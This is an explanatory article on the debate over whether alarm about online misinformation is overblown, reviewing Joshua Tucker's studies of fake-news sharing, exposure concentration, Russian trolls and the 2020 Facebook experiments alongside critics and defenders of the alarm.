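# Joshua A. Tucker on whether alarm about misinformation is overblown

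## What is the dispute over misinformation alarm, and how did Joshua Tucker come into it?

Joshua A. Tucker is a political scientist at New York University who studies how social media affects politics. Social scientists often cite his teams' studies when they argue about whether the public, the press and governments worry too much about online misinformation, which is false or misleading information spread with or without intent to deceive. (Disinformation is the narrower term for falsehoods spread to deceive.) The worry grew sharply in 2016, when many commentators blamed lies on social media for the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election, and it has not faded much since. Noema's *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (2025) notes that leaders surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top short-term global risk two years running,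 ahead of war. Some researchers think the evidence comes nowhere near supporting that ranking, while others think those researchers are playing down a serious danger.

Tucker's early work was on elections, voting and protest in East-Central Europe and the former Soviet Union, and he still directs NYU's center for the study of Russia. For more than a decade he has also used social media data to study echo chambers, polarization and foreign influence campaigns, and he co-directs the university's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics. He and Talia Jomini Stroud led the academic side of the 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study, in which outside researchers worked with Meta, the platforms' owner, on experiments during the US presidential campaign.

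### Three questions in one

The question of whether the alarm is overblown combines at least three questions: how much misinformation people see (prevalence), what seeing it does to their beliefs or behaviour (effect), and whether harm builds up in a small, heavily exposed or receptive group even though the average person hardly changes (concentrated risk).

Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, a website invents a story that regulators have quietly recalled a common blood-pressure pill. Twenty million people see the headline, so exposure is widespread. But nearly all of them scroll past, don't take the pill anyway, or ask a pharmacist, and the national rate of pill-taking doesn't measurably change. Meanwhile, 3,000 members of an online group that already distrusts doctors see the story every day for a month, and 200 of them stop taking their medicine. A researcher who surveys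 5,000 adults at random should expect to reach 0.15 members of that group, which in practice means none. The survey would find no effect, which is correct for the average person but misses the 200 people at risk of a stroke. Low prevalence doesn't show a weak effect either, because a story that only 3,000 people ever see might convince all of them.

### The case against the alarm

Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi, three critics of the alarm, present their case as a list of six misconceptions. The first is that misinformation is just a social media problem. Researchers concentrate on social media partly because its data are easy to collect. In May 2022 Google Scholar listed 578 papers with both "fake news" and "social media" in the title and only seven with "fake news" and "television", although television carries politicians' falsehoods to very large audiences.

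The second misconception is that the internet is rife with misinformation. Large counts of fake-news activity are misleading without a total to compare them with. The top 20 fake stories on Facebook drew nearly nine million shares, reactions and comments in about three months before the 2016 US election. If each of Facebook's 1.5 billion users had taken just one of these actions a week, those nine million would have made up 0.042 percent of the total. The third misconception is that falsehood travels faster than truth, an idea that owes much to a 2018 study by Vosoughi and colleagues. They compared stories that fact-checkers had rated true or false, which left out the large amount of news that nobody contests. Some of that news, such as coverage of a royal wedding, spreads very fast.

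The remaining three misconceptions concern how people respond to misinformation. People share things to joke, to vent or to show which side they are on, so a share is poor evidence of belief. Surveys also inflate the number of misinformed people, because many offer no "don't know" option and respondents guess. Luskin and colleagues (2018) found that 25 percent of answers were wrong when the question format encouraged guessing, but only 5 percent of people held the wrong belief with confidence. Early in the pandemic, 4 percent of Americans in one survey reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach. When Litman and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise, the alarming answers came entirely from careless or mischievous respondents, who also made impossible claims such as having recently had a fatal heart attack. The last misconception is that misinformation strongly drives behaviour. The critics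 reply that people mostly consume falsehoods they were already disposed to accept.

Some critics also call the alarm a "moral panic", meaning public fear out of proportion to its object. Their favourite precedent is Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*. Newspapers reported mass hysteria, and the psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic support by estimating that a million Americans had believed in the Martian invasion. Later historical work suggests that few people listened and fewer believed. This is quite a persuasive account of how a false alarm could survive among educated people, but it can't show that the present alarm is false, since people also panic about real dangers. Critics need the evidence on misinformation's prevalence and effects to show that.

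Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, offers a more general reason to doubt the alarm. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*, a podcast debate with the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden, Mercier argues that humans would not have evolved to communicate as they do if listening to others had harmed our ancestors on balance. He concludes that people must be reasonably good at judging who is competent and who means well, a skill that even three-year-olds show to some degree. Advertising, political campaigns and religious proselytizing all have very small effects, he says, and he sees no reason why misinformation should be different. He thinks the modern environment mostly makes people too suspicious of true information. For example, he says, many ignore even hurricane warnings. When false stories do thrive, he thinks it is because an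 audience wanted them.

Mercier grants that deception sometimes works and that communication only has to be beneficial on average. A minority of listeners could therefore still be badly fooled, so his argument bears on mass persuasion but hardly at all on risk concentrated in that minority.

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make a narrower case that takes the minority seriously. They consider only false and inflammatory content on social media, and reject three common claims: that average exposure to it is high, that algorithms are mainly responsible for that exposure, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization. For example, Facebook estimated that Russian "troll" content reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. That content made up 0.004 percent of what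 Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds.

They still want platforms to measure exposure in "the tails of the distribution", among the few people who consume a great deal of this material, and to be held accountable for helping its producers reach and profit from those people. They also expect the problem to be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is much less research. In 2020 only 13 percent of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the US. They admit that most of the studies they rely on rate whole websites rather than individual claims, and so count accurate articles on unreliable sites as misinformation and miss false articles on reliable ones.

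### The case for taking it seriously

On the day the review appeared, *Nature* also published a comment titled "Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you ...". Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky, van der Linden and four colleagues, all researchers who warn of harm, wrote it. With a year of major elections under way, they argued that false information can "boost polarization and undermine trust in electoral processes". For *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), Undark put those words to David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research who co-wrote the review. Rothschild did not think the comment was necessarily wrong, but he couldn't see "who they're yelling at", since his team wanted to fight misinformation where it does its damage.

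The same seven authors returned to the subject at greater length in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024). They dispute the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on important outcomes. They argue that its prevalence is not negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions", and that it does change important beliefs and behaviours.

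In *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (2024), Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues set out the reasoning about causes in more detail. Critics often describe misinformation as a symptom of deeper troubles, such as distrust of institutions, but a symptom can still have consequences. If distrust makes someone receptive to a false vaccine story, and the story then deepens the distrust, both are causes, much as a fire needs both oxygen and a lit match. They argue that calling misinformation merely a symptom implies that nothing would change if all of it vanished. That is surely implausible, but most critics don't go that far. Mercier, for one, allows that misinformation plays a role "at the margin". The argument therefore rules out an effect of zero but doesn't show how large the effect is.

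Their point about accumulation is a stronger argument against the critics. Many sources can contribute to one false narrative, and people can pick up the gist from friends or respectable news outlets without ever visiting a dubious site. Repetition also makes a claim feel truer. A study that counts visits to fake-news websites, or shows someone a false headline once, will miss most of these effects.

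Some of the better causal evidence comes from health research. The position of cable channels varies more or less at random between American localities, and Tay and colleagues cite research that used this variation to show that exposure to unreliable news sources reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. Because the source was television, the finding fits the critics' complaint that the field focuses too much on social media, but it counts against their view that misinformation barely affects behaviour.

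Election denial is the political case that these researchers emphasize most. Arceneaux and Truex (2022) found that nearly 75 percent of Republicans considered the 2020 result legitimate on election day, but only around 40 percent did a few days later, as Trump stepped up his false claims of fraud. His claims may have persuaded them, but Republicans also learned in those same days that they had lost, and losers are readier to believe that the other side cheated. Mercier would say that the demand for such claims came first. Van der Linden generally replies to that kind of argument by asking where people's prior leanings come from, and he thinks earlier falsehoods helped to shape them. These figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The case does show how much findings about misinformation depend on which sources researchers examine, because the main source of this falsehood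 was a sitting president, whom a list of fake-news websites would hardly cover.

Van der Linden also points out that a few percentage points can decide a close election, so a campaign of lies need only sway a vulnerable subgroup. On this idea that the risk is concentrated, the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. In *A Field’s Dilemmas* (*Science*, 2024), Lewandowsky and Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of the *Nature* review, both discuss "Pizzagate", the conspiracy theory that led a man to fire a rifle in a Washington pizza parlor where he believed Democrats were holding children captive. Lewandowsky takes the case as proof that absurd beliefs can lead to action. Nyhan notes that millions of people encountered the theory and one turned up with a gun, so he expects the harm to be concentrated at the extremes.

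### What counts as misinformation

In January 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported in a headline that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that federal health officials were investigating. The article was accurate and made clear that nobody had established a link. More than 54 million people in the US saw it on Facebook, and many of them presumably read only the headline.

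Whether that headline was misinformation depends on the definition. Researchers who judge by the outlet's reputation would say it was not, as would those who count only claims that fact-checkers have rated false. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, counts it as misinformation because its definition covers signs of manipulation from any source, and the headline implied causation where there was only a sequence of events. Nyhan objects to using one word for so much. The choice of definition can reverse the conclusion about how common misinformation is. Fabricated news makes up a fraction of one percent of the American media diet, while misleading vaccine headlines from reputable outlets reached far more Facebook users than the vaccine stories that fact-checkers had flagged.

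A narrow definition of misinformation gives clean counts but leaves out material that may do more harm in total. A broad one includes that material but requires researchers to decide what misleads, which is much harder to do without political bias. It also changes the remedy, since a platform can take down an invented story but can hardly take down an accurate newspaper report. The critics are not always consistent about definitions. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi define misinformation broadly, to include everything false or misleading, yet the low prevalence figures they quote come from studies of fake news and unreliable sites. They also urge researchers to move on from blatant fakes to subtler, slanted uses of true information, which is close to what Ecker's side has been asking for.

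Nickl, Sultan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Global Crisis or Overblown Problem?* that the field has fewer genuine disagreements than it first appears to have. That seems right about prevalence but is less clear about effects. Mercier and van der Linden largely agree on definitions, and both put fake news at roughly 1 to 5 percent of news consumption, yet they still disagree about its effects. One example is Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Mercier said that heavy media coverage had not lowered vaccination rates, apparently with American data in mind, while van der Linden said there had been a massive drop. Undark's fact-check found a drop in Britain and, in the United States, a rise in claims of vaccine injury. This supports van der Linden on Britain and suggests the two were partly arguing about different countries.

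### Tucker's place in the argument

Tucker does not appear to have debated either camp directly, so his position has to be inferred from his studies and commentary. Both camps cite his work. The critics cite a study he wrote with Andrew Guess and Jonathan Nagler, which found that most people shared no fake news on Facebook during the 2016 campaign. Lewandowsky and his colleagues cite a later Facebook study, which Tucker co-wrote with many others, for its finding that most misinformation circulated in a part of the news system whose audience was almost entirely conservative.

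Tucker's nearest thing to a general statement may be the podcast episode *Just how much misinformation is out there?* (Jones-Rooy and Tucker, 2025), whose description credits him with the point that "received wisdom is not the same thing as scientific findings". The research he mentions in it includes the study behind the tiny figure for fake news in the American media diet and the study of vaccine headlines on Facebook, in which researchers estimated that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated had users not seen such stories. In the Noema essay, researchers at Tucker's center go further towards the critics, arguing that the field has overstated online misinformation's role in politics. Tucker co-directs the center but need not share their view.

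## How much misinformation do Tucker's studies find, and who sees it?

The study that critics of the alarm cite is about what people shared, which is easier to observe than what they saw. In *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) matched survey answers to records of what the same people had posted on Facebook during the 2016 campaign, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 3,500 Americans in the spring of 2016 and twice more before the election. Eight days after the vote, it began asking them by email for temporary access to their Facebook profiles. About 2,700 of them used Facebook, roughly half of those agreed, and the team matched 1,191 profiles to survey answers. The researchers could see the links these people had posted on their own timelines, but not posts they had since deleted or what had appeared in their news feeds.

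The team started with 30 websites that the BuzzFeed News journalist Craig Silverman had identified as leading sources of intentionally false election stories. They removed any site that an existing classifier labeled as hard news, including partisan outlets such as Breitbart. The remaining 21 sites were mostly pro-Trump and included the Denver Guardian and Ending the Fed. The team counted every article from these sites as fake news, whether or not the article was false.

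Of the 1,191 people, 1,090 (91.5 percent) had shared nothing from the 21 sites. Another 63 had shared exactly one article, and four had shared more than ten. Infrequent posting doesn't explain this, since 61 percent had posted between 100 and 1,000 links of some kind. Among Republicans, 18.1 percent had shared at least one fake news article, compared with 3.5 percent of Democrats. That gap is roughly what one would expect, given that most of the fake news available favoured Trump.

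Age made the most consistent difference. People over 65 shared an average of 0.75 fake news articles, compared with 0.26 for the next-oldest group. After adjusting for ideology, education and the number of links posted, Guess and colleagues estimated that people over 65 shared nearly seven times as many as people under 30. That estimate is imprecise because so few people shared anything. The standard error is consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to 29, and a different list of sites gave a ratio between three and four. Older people shared more whichever list the team used. The team suggests that older people may have weaker digital skills, or that ageing memory may make familiar falsehoods harder to resist, but they couldn't test either idea or rule out that older people simply had more fake news in their feeds. Most older users shared none. NewsLab's summary of the study reports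 that 11 percent of people 65 and over shared any, compared with 3 percent of those under 30.

### What the 2019 study can support

Critics have good reason to cite this study as evidence that most people shared no fake news on Facebook in 2016, although half of the Facebook users in the study declined to provide their data. It is weaker evidence that misinformation in general is rare, because it covers only 21 notorious websites.

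The sharing figure is weaker still as evidence about what people saw, and Tucker has stretched it a little himself. *Misunderstood mechanics*, a Brookings essay he co-wrote ahead of the 2024 elections, cites the "over 90%" figure as part of its evidence that misinformation often doesn't reach most of the online public. But one person's post can appear in hundreds of feeds. The median American adult user has 273 Facebook friends, according to *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024). If 8.5 percent of users share fake news and are spread evenly across the network, that user has about 23 friends who shared some. Sharers actually cluster together, and Facebook shows people only some of their friends' posts, so the number of people who saw fake news could be much lower than this suggests, but the sharing figure can't be used to work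 it out.

The study also describes one country in one year. Guess and Nagler, in *Who was most likely to share fake news in 2016*, warned that much had probably changed by 2019, partly because Facebook had started to act against such content. Sharing may be more common elsewhere. *Who shares fake news on social media*, a study of six countries in sub-Saharan Africa, reports that 13.8 percent of participants shared a false story linking a vaccine to infertility. But the comparison is loose, because the researchers in Africa showed the story to every participant, whereas the Americans had to come across false stories on their own.

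### A few people see most of it

To measure exposure, researchers need to know what appeared on people's screens, which platforms rarely disclose. On Twitter, researchers have worked around this by collecting all posts from the accounts a person follows and treating them as potential exposures.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, including Tucker, studied 1,496 Americans who had given YouGov their Twitter account names. They searched 1.2 billion posts from the eight months before the 2016 election for those from accounts that Twitter later identified as belonging to the Internet Research Agency, an organization close to the Russian government whose staff posed as Americans. Most of the Russian posts reached people indirectly, through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

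By this measure, 63 percent of respondents had at least one Russian post in their timelines, which the team scaled up to about 32 million Americans. But 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. A rough calculation from the team's totals gives the remaining 90 percent an average of about ten Russian posts each over the eight months. Some concentration is normal on Twitter, but the top 1 percent accounted for only 24 percent of exposures to news media posts and 37 percent of exposures to politicians' posts. The exact figure of 70 percent is somewhat uncertain, since 1 percent of this sample is only 15 people.

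People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. They were already likely to vote for Trump, which is one reason Eady and colleagues doubt that the campaign changed many votes. In the campaign's last month, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median respondent had no Russian posts. The Russian operation was small by comparison, but these counts don't measure misinformation, because the team included every post from the Russian accounts, true or false, and didn't check whether the politicians' posts were accurate.

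A separate group, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), found the same pattern for fake news more generally. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, they matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter registration records and counted political links to about 300 suspect websites. One percent of the accounts received 80 percent of the exposures, and 0.1 percent, or about 16 accounts, did nearly 80 percent of the sharing.

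An average is misleading when exposure is this concentrated. If 100,000 users have one million exposures to fake stories between them, the mean is ten each. But if the top 1 percent receive 80 percent of those exposures, these 1,000 people see about 800 fake stories each and the other 99,000 see about two, so the mean is far from typical for either group. Shielding only the 1,000 would remove four times as many exposures as shielding everyone else.

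The actual concentration is probably somewhat lower than 80 percent, because potential exposure overstates how much the heaviest users see. The median "superconsumer" in the Grinberg data had almost 4,700 political links a day in their feed, or one every 12 seconds through a 16-hour day, which is more than anyone reads. Grinberg and colleagues also suspect that many of the most active accounts were partly automated. For people outside the extreme 1 percent, they estimated about 204 potential exposures in the last month of the campaign, or about ten actual exposures if people saw 5 percent of them.

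### Is 89 percent credible a reassuring figure?

*Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021) used counts of actual views on Facebook. Facebook had released data on links that users had publicly shared more than 100 times, with random noise added to protect privacy. The team, which again included Tucker, classified nearly 967,000 of these links from 2018 using scores from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100. They counted sites scoring 60 or more as credible. Credible sites received 89 percent of views and about 84 percent of shares.

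That is much better than the public imagines. In a 2018 Knight Foundation study mentioned in the paper, Americans thought 65 percent of the news on social media was misinformation. But the researchers called the circulation of the other 11 percent "nontrivial". Americans viewed links to the rated news sites more than 124 billion times that year, so 11 percent is over 13 billion views. News is a small part of Facebook, though. According to the Brookings essay, it made up less than 7 percent of what the average American adult user saw in the months before the 2020 election. Multiplying the two percentages, which come from different years and datasets, suggests that low-credibility news made up less than 1 percent of the average feed. All three figures can describe much the same situation, but they make the problem seem larger or smaller, and people on each side of this dispute can choose the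 one they like.

The 89 percent is also an average over very different groups. Low-credibility sites supplied 19 percent of the news links that very conservative users viewed, compared with 7 percent for very liberal users. The share was 18 percent for people 65 and over and 8 percent for those aged 25 to 34.

After the paper came out, Facebook admitted that the data accidentally left out users who rarely interacted with political pages, who accounted for about 40 percent of the views. Guess and colleagues reran everything on the full data and found the same patterns, with slightly different numbers.

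### Seeing a false story and believing it

Counting exposures doesn't separate people who believe a false story from people who don't. Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) tried to do so in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*. On each of 31 weekdays between November 2019 and February 2020, the team, which included Tucker, picked the most popular article from each of five groups of news sites, including three groups of low-quality sites. Six professional fact-checkers assessed each article. They reached a verdict on 139, judging 102 true and 37 false or misleading. About 90 Americans also read each article within 48 hours of its publication and said whether they thought it was true.

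The researchers then estimated how many Twitter users of each ideological leaning had followed someone who shared the article, and multiplied that by the proportion of survey respondents with the same leaning who believed it. In symbols, the number of receptive users for article *j* is

*r<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *x<sub>ij</sub>* *p<sub>ij</sub>*

where *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of exposed users in ideological group *i* and *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the proportion of that group who believe the article. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives see a story that 40 percent of liberals and 10 percent of conservatives believe, it has 200 exposed users and 50 receptive ones.

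The 37 false or misleading articles produced 16.5 million potential exposures, of which 5.8 million were among users likely to believe them. Counting all exposures therefore overstates the potential for false belief by a factor of nearly three. It also misrepresents who is at risk, because the people who saw the false stories had fairly mixed politics, while those likely to believe them were more often at the ideological extremes. For true articles, a much larger share of exposures were among likely believers, 375 million of 492 million.

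Still, 5.8 million is a lot for 37 articles, so "few people see it" is an awkward summary. People likely to believe a false article also tend to see it early, and on average an article reached half of this receptive audience within three hours. In the team's simulations, making a false story 75 percent less visible from the start cut exposure among receptive users by 68 percent, but waiting more than ten hours for a fact-check reduced the benefit to 25 percent or less.

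All these totals are upper estimates. Tokita and colleagues assumed that every follower of a sharer eventually saw the article, and a user who followed sharers of five articles counts five times. They also predicted belief from ideology alone. A "receptive" user is someone who would probably say the story was true, whether or not it changed their mind.

### How few sharers reached millions in 2020

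The 2020 election project with Meta gave researchers a much fuller view of Facebook. In one study from the project, González-Bailón and colleagues, including Tucker and several Meta employees, traced about one billion posts that American adults re-shared between July 2020 and February 2021. They mapped each post's spread as a tree, with the original at the root and a new branch each time someone clicked the re-share button. For privacy reasons, they had detailed data only on the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 re-shares. Facebook's fact-checking partners had rated about 114,000 of these false, and the team counted those as misinformation.

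Most content on Facebook reached large audiences through broadcasts from Pages, the public profiles that celebrities, news outlets and brands use. Ordinary users, by contrast, started 89 percent of the false posts, which moved slowly from friend to friend in long chains. About 1 percent of users did most of the re-sharing, yet the posts reached millions of others. This affects how we read the 2019 study, because a tiny minority of sharers can evidently reach a large audience.

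The amount of misinformation also changed sharply within a few months. Widely shared false posts drew around 50 million views a day in July, fell almost to zero just before election day, jumped the day after, and rose again in December. The researchers think Facebook's moderation is the simplest explanation. Facebook introduced emergency measures around the election and withdrew many of them in late November and December. Its ongoing penalties applied mostly to Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted falsehoods, rather than to individuals, which would explain why misinformation spread from friend to friend. The researchers can't prove this, because they had no comparison group and Meta didn't provide the details they requested about its interventions. But if they are right, a low count of misinformation may partly reflect a platform's efforts to suppress it, so it wouldn't show that those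 efforts were unnecessary.

### What lists of bad websites miss

The usual method, monitoring sources, would on its own have missed 86 percent of the 114,000 false posts in the same data. Only about 16,000 came from a source that the team could label untrustworthy because of repeated false ratings. This is partly because the label couldn't apply to individual users, but lists of websites leave them out too. Some of the false posts didn't depend on a link to a website. A phone video of a woman complaining that poll workers were handing out Sharpie pens to invalidate ballots was re-shared 115,000 times, and a block of text about Kamala Harris and abortion was re-shared 468,000 times.

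Fact-checkers' ratings catch posts like these but miss others. Meta exempted politicians' own claims on their Pages from fact-checking, so a false statement by a president could reach his followers without being counted. Website lists also miss such a statement when a reputable outlet repeats it in a headline, because the link counts as credible news. A misleading headline on an accurate story, like the *Chicago Tribune*'s about the doctor who died after vaccination, counts as credible news too. The results also depend heavily on how researchers classify outlets. Breitbart was not classified as fake news in the 2019 study and was classified as a credible source in the one that produced the 89 percent figure.

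Guess and colleagues checked whether accurate articles on bad sites had distorted their results. They repeated the analysis using only links to stories that fact-checkers had debunked, and the main results held. There was no such check for what the studies left out. The 89 percent figure excludes YouTube because NewsGuard gave it no score. None of the six studies covers private messages, so their figures would not include a rumour that spreads through family group chats.

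## Do his studies show that misinformation does little harm?

Tucker's teams have counted exposures and also looked for changes in what people believe and how they vote. The study of Russian trolls on Twitter did both. YouGov asked the same 1,496 users about eight political issues, including Trump's border wall, in April 2016 and again in late October, and after the election it asked how they had voted. This let Eady and colleagues check whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines had moved towards Trump's positions, come to see the candidates as further apart, or changed their vote.

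They found no sign of any of this. For voting, they estimated from their model that Trump's support in the sample was 0.18 percentage points lower than it would have been with no Russian posts, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher.

### What a null result leaves open

A null result rules out only effects larger than the study could have detected. For 17 of 18 measures of attitudes, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average). But in a field experiment they cite, televised issue ads shifted people's views by about 0.01 standard deviations, so the trolls could have been ten times as persuasive as those ads without the study detecting it.

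In a footnote to the 2024 Brookings essay, Tucker and his co-authors concede that something with no impact on the vast majority of people could still tip a very close election. A survey could easily miss such an effect. Suppose a state casts five million votes and the winner's margin is 20,000. If 10,001 of the winner's voters, or 0.2 percent of all voters, had switched to the loser, the loser would have won. A random survey of 1,500 voters would include about three of these people. Its estimate of a candidate's vote share would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500) ≈ 0.013), more than six times the 0.2-point shift.

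The troll study does better than this, because it followed the same people over time and most of them never changed their minds. But its interval reaches 0.78 points, so it can't rule out an effect of 0.2 points. Eady and colleagues point out that Clinton would have needed to flip several states. They give Trump's closest win as Wisconsin, by 0.77 points, but Michigan was closer, at about 0.2 points, and a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes.

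But their estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. A shift of 0.78 points among them comes to about 0.16 points across the whole electorate. That could have reversed the result in Michigan, but not in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, where nearly 0.4 percent of voters would have had to switch. Clinton needed all three states. So the study supports Tucker's view of the 2016 result better than the footnote might suggest. This conclusion assumes that the trolls' influence was spread evenly across states and that the correlation reflects the posts' effect on people. The second assumption is weaker because people choose whom to follow.

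### Changing the feed, or switching it off

The 2020 project with Meta could test causes directly, because the company could change what randomly chosen users saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment in which 23,377 users saw about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. They also saw less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including polarization and belief in false claims. In another experiment, Meta replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one showing the newest posts first. Users then saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization did not measurably change. The Brookings essay states that the experiments with Facebook's algorithm had "no effect" on political attitudes or beliefs, which is a stronger claim than "no measurable effect".

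The most drastic test took people off the platforms. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, including Tucker, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a randomly chosen 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for one week.

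Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on polarization, turnout or trust in the election. Some of these null results are much more precise than the troll study's. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations on issue polarization and the election's perceived legitimacy. Their best estimate for hostility towards the other party was a fall of 0.031 standard deviations, which was not significant once they had corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. By one estimate, this hostility has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so if the 0.031 figure is right, five extra weeks off Facebook undid about a year and a half of the increase.

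The results on false beliefs are less reassuring. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news but seemed slightly better at telling true claims from misinformation. They were less likely to believe, for example, that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. The overall improvement was 0.042 standard deviations, about 7 percent of the gap between people with and without a college degree, and it missed the team's preset significance threshold. The team also estimated a shift away from Trump of 1.16 points of the two-party vote, which missed the threshold too. Neither effect is established, but the experiment does not show that Facebook leaves beliefs and votes unchanged. The summary of Allcott and colleagues on the website of Tucker's center reports "little or no effect" on beliefs about election fraud. That matches the result for their survey question about whether elections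 are conducted without fraud, but not the result for the one about fraudulent ballots.

The experiment also cut participants off from everything else on Facebook, from friends' photos to accurate news, so it can't isolate the effect of misinformation. And people who leave Facebook can still hear about what's posted there from friends and relatives who stay.

Another difficulty is that Facebook's emergency measures around the election overlapped with the project's experiments. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that these measures had reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. If so, the experiment compared the newest-first feed with an algorithmic feed that had less untrustworthy news than usual. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it can't show whether the results would hold at a more typical time. The project's researchers did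 not claim that the autumn of 2020 was typical. Allcott and colleagues, for example, wrote that they did not know what the effects would have been in another year or outside an election period.

An experiment in Brazil comes closer to testing misinformation itself, and it covers private messaging. In *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, which Tucker co-wrote, WhatsApp users cut their exposure to images and videos in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election. They came across fewer false rumours, but this had limited effects on their beliefs or polarization. The result fits the critics' view that false stories mostly fail to persuade. But someone who has heard for years that voting machines are rigged is unlikely to change their mind after missing a few weeks of videos about it.

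### Harm in particular places

Tucker's teams have found clearer signs of harm in particular situations. Schools, governments and platforms often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson, Tucker and colleagues tested that advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). In the first, about 3,000 Americans judged popular articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search for more information first. This encouragement made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19 percent.

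In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6 percent changed their answer to true. Only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false or misleading. The effect was about the same size when new participants judged the same articles months later.

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a good number of unreliable sites, but not among those who got only very reliable ones. The results depended heavily on the search terms. One article claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates had left the US facing an "engineered famine". Searches with the word "famine" alone returned no unreliable sites, but 63 percent of searches for "engineered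 famine" returned at least one, probably because reliable outlets don't use the phrase.

In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from this last experiment and concluded that how people search matters more than whether they do. Those who correctly identified a misleading article made more searches on average (1.8 against 1.5) and used fewer words from its headline in their queries. Searching can also help, as in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a small study of 104 people in which participants found false videos less credible after searching.

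There are other reasons to be cautious about the finding. Searching also increased belief in true articles, and in the first and fifth experiments this increase was larger than the one for false articles. For someone who mostly reads accurate news, searching may do more good than harm. The professional fact-checkers also disagreed fairly often about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues excluded false articles whose verdict would have changed with a single vote, the main effect was no longer significant in two of four experiments.

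Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Mercier's argument that people are reasonably good at deciding what to trust. Someone who checks a story, as a careful reader should, may end up worse informed than someone who scrolled past it.

Recommendation systems can also bring false claims to the people most inclined to believe them. For a 2022 study, James Bisbee, Tucker and colleagues had YouTube users follow the site's recommendations around the time of the 2020 election. YouTube recommended about three times as many videos about election fraud to those who most doubted the election's legitimacy as to those who doubted it least. The difference was only about eight videos out of roughly 400, and the study did not measure whether the videos deepened anyone's doubts.

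The strongest evidence of large-scale harm comes from outside Tucker's group. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (*Science*, 2024) estimated that vaccine-sceptical stories on Facebook may have prevented as many as three million vaccinations. They used survey experiments to measure how much such stories lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and combined the results with the number of times users had seen each story. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but unflagged stories that merely raised doubts had so many more views that their estimated total effect was 46 times as large.

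The figure of three million is an extrapolation, and it depends on whether a drop in intention in a survey carries over to people scrolling through Facebook, and then to actual vaccinations. But as in the close election, an effect too small to show up in a survey of 1,500 people can matter a great deal when tens of millions see the message.

### What Tucker has argued in public

In *The Limited Room for Russian Troll Influence in 2016*, Tucker (2020) put himself on "team 'overblown'", but only about the claim that Russian trolls' posts had changed the election result. He argued that most voters had made up their minds before the campaign began, and that the trolls' posts were a tiny fraction of what people saw, with many linking to ordinary American news. He doubted that the posts had swayed even thousands of people. He made no such claim about Russia's hacking and leaking of private material,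 which he thought might have changed news coverage late in the campaign.

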